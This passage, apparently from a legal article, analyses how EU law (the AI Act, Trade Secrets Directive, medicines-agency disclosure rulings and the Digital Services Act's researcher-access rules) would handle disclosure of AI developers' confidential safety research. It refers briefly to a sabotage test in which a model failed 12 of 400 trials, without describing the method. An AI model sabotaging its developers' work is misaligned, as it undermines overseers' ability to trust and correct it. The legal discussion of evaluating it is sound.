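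Article 78 of the AI Act exempts the cases in Article 5 of the Trade Secrets Directive from its duty to protect trade secrets. *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) interprets this exemption as including disclosure that EU law requires, although that permission is in Article 3 of the directive. Legislators wrote Article 5 mainly as defences for people whom a company sues, so it is uncertain how far it would let the Commission publish a provider's secrets on its own initiative.

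Margoni and King mainly argue that a company should not judge its own secrecy claims. They rely on *CK v Dun & Bradstreet* (2025), in which a mobile phone operator had refused an Austrian woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. She asked how the check worked, and the firm that ran it cited trade secrets. The Court of Justice held that the firm must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which would weigh her rights against the firm's. Margoni and King would apply the same approach to AI, requiring the provider to prove its claim and an authority to give reasons that a court can review. Their proposal is attractive, but the woman had a statutory right to an explanation of a decision about her, and members of the public have no such right to see a developer's safety tests.

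The procedural rules adopt much of this approach when the Commission is considering a fine. The Commission can require a company to justify its secrecy claim for each document and supply a redacted version. If the Commission disagrees with a claim, it must give the company a week to object, then issue a reasoned decision at least a week before disclosure. The company can use that second week to ask a judge to suspend the decision. In 2013, the glassmaker Pilkington won such a suspension for parts of a cartel decision. Section 5 of the FRONTIER Act guarantees neither the chance to object nor the delay before disclosure. But the European procedure covers only information obtained for proceedings that the Commission has formally opened, so it might not apply to the answers to the August requests.

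These rules also cover a competitor's secrets. If the Commission accused a provider of weak monitoring and relied on comparisons with a rival, the provider's outside lawyers and experts could normally read the whole file, but its employees would see only redacted documents.

### Drug trials and platform data

EU law sometimes lets a regulator release companies' information to people who request it. In January 2020 the Court of Justice ruled against two companies that wanted the European Medicines Agency (EMA) to withhold their studies from people who had requested them. PTC Therapeutics was trying to protect a clinical study report on a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, and MSD Animal Health was trying to protect toxicology reports on a flea and tick treatment for pets. The Court disagreed with its adviser, who had recommended a general presumption that such reports are confidential.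 It held that a company must show how releasing a particular passage would harm its commercial interests, and that the harm must be reasonably foreseeable and not hypothetical.

EMA had already removed some details from the PTC report, such as batch numbers and the method for measuring the drug's concentration. The same approach to the sabotage test would release the 12 failures in 400 trials and withhold the premise. Spina Alì and Yu's *Artificial Intelligence between Transparency and Secrecy* likewise proposes borrowing solutions for AI from the medicines sector.

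There are two difficulties. Drug companies have a period of data exclusivity, generally eight years, during which a rival can't rely on their trials to get its own product approved in the EU. AI developers have nothing comparable, so publication could do them more commercial harm. The Court also treats investigation files differently from approval files. Since *Commission v EnBW* (2014), the Commission has been able to presume that documents in a cartel file are confidential without examining each one. It would probably claim the same presumption for a file on a provider it suspected of breaking the AI Act, even though that might be the file the public most wants to read.

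The Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, offers a more controlled form of release. Under its Article 40, academic and other non-commercial researchers can apply for internal data from very large platforms and search engines to study systemic risks. The national regulator that reviews the application is usually Ireland's, because most of the big platforms have their European headquarters there. It checks that the researchers are independent and can keep the data secure. If it approves the project, it orders the platform to provide access.

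The platform then has 15 days to object that access would seriously endanger security or confidential information, particularly trade secrets. If it objects, it must propose another way to provide the data, or other data that would serve the purpose, and the regulator decides within another 15 days. The researchers must publish their results free of charge. This procedure is close to the controlled release that Morten recommends for American agencies, with the advantage that the company has to help find a solution. Platforms may still resist. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data under a separate clause of the same article.

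The AI Act has no equivalent provision for vetted researchers. A university laboratory that wanted to check the count of 12 failures could ask the developer or request documents from the Commission, but it could not apply for access to the transcripts as a vetted researcher. The Commission's own experts could check the count, but the procedural rules give them no right to publish it.

### What the statutes settle

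EU legislators settled several questions that American courts would have to decide under the Constitution. A provider can't avoid a request for its weights by arguing that AI is not a closely regulated industry, because European law doesn't use that category. It also matters little whether an appointed expert is a private party or a government agent, since the expert works for the Commission and shares its duty of secrecy. A provider could still argue that a demand violates the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, but the dispute would mostly be about whether the demand was proportionate.

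EU law is less settled on whether trade secrets are property. Margoni and King explain that scholars and courts have variously linked them to the right to property, the right to privacy and the freedom to conduct a business. The Trade Secrets Directive doesn't choose between these. Compensation also differs. An American company can claim money when the government lawfully takes its secret but has a weak claim if an official leaks it. In Europe, an unlawful leak can lead to damages, but in *FIAMM v Council and Commission* (2008) the Court of Justice held that the EU is generally not liable for harm from lawful legislation. The court left room for an exception if a law destroyed the substance of a property right. A law that forced developers to publish their best testing methods might raise the question of whether that exception applies.

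No European Union law settles these conflicts yet. The AI Act makes providers publish a summary of their training data, but not their safety research. The voluntary code of practice asks signatories to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, but lets them leave out sensitive commercial information. A University of Oxford (2025) law blog warned that companies could frustrate even the act's existing transparency duties by claiming that basic features of their systems are proprietary.

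The act also leaves unclear how much research on unreleased models the Commission can demand. It generally excludes research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market, but it requires providers of systemic-risk models to assess dangers that may stem from the models' development as well as their use. The Commission would have a good claim to the transcripts if a developer ran the sabotage test on a model that it later released. If the model was used only inside the company, to help build its successor, the developer could argue that the act doesn't apply. California already requires large developers to send summaries of the risks from such internal use to the state, so its law may reach further than the EU's on this point.
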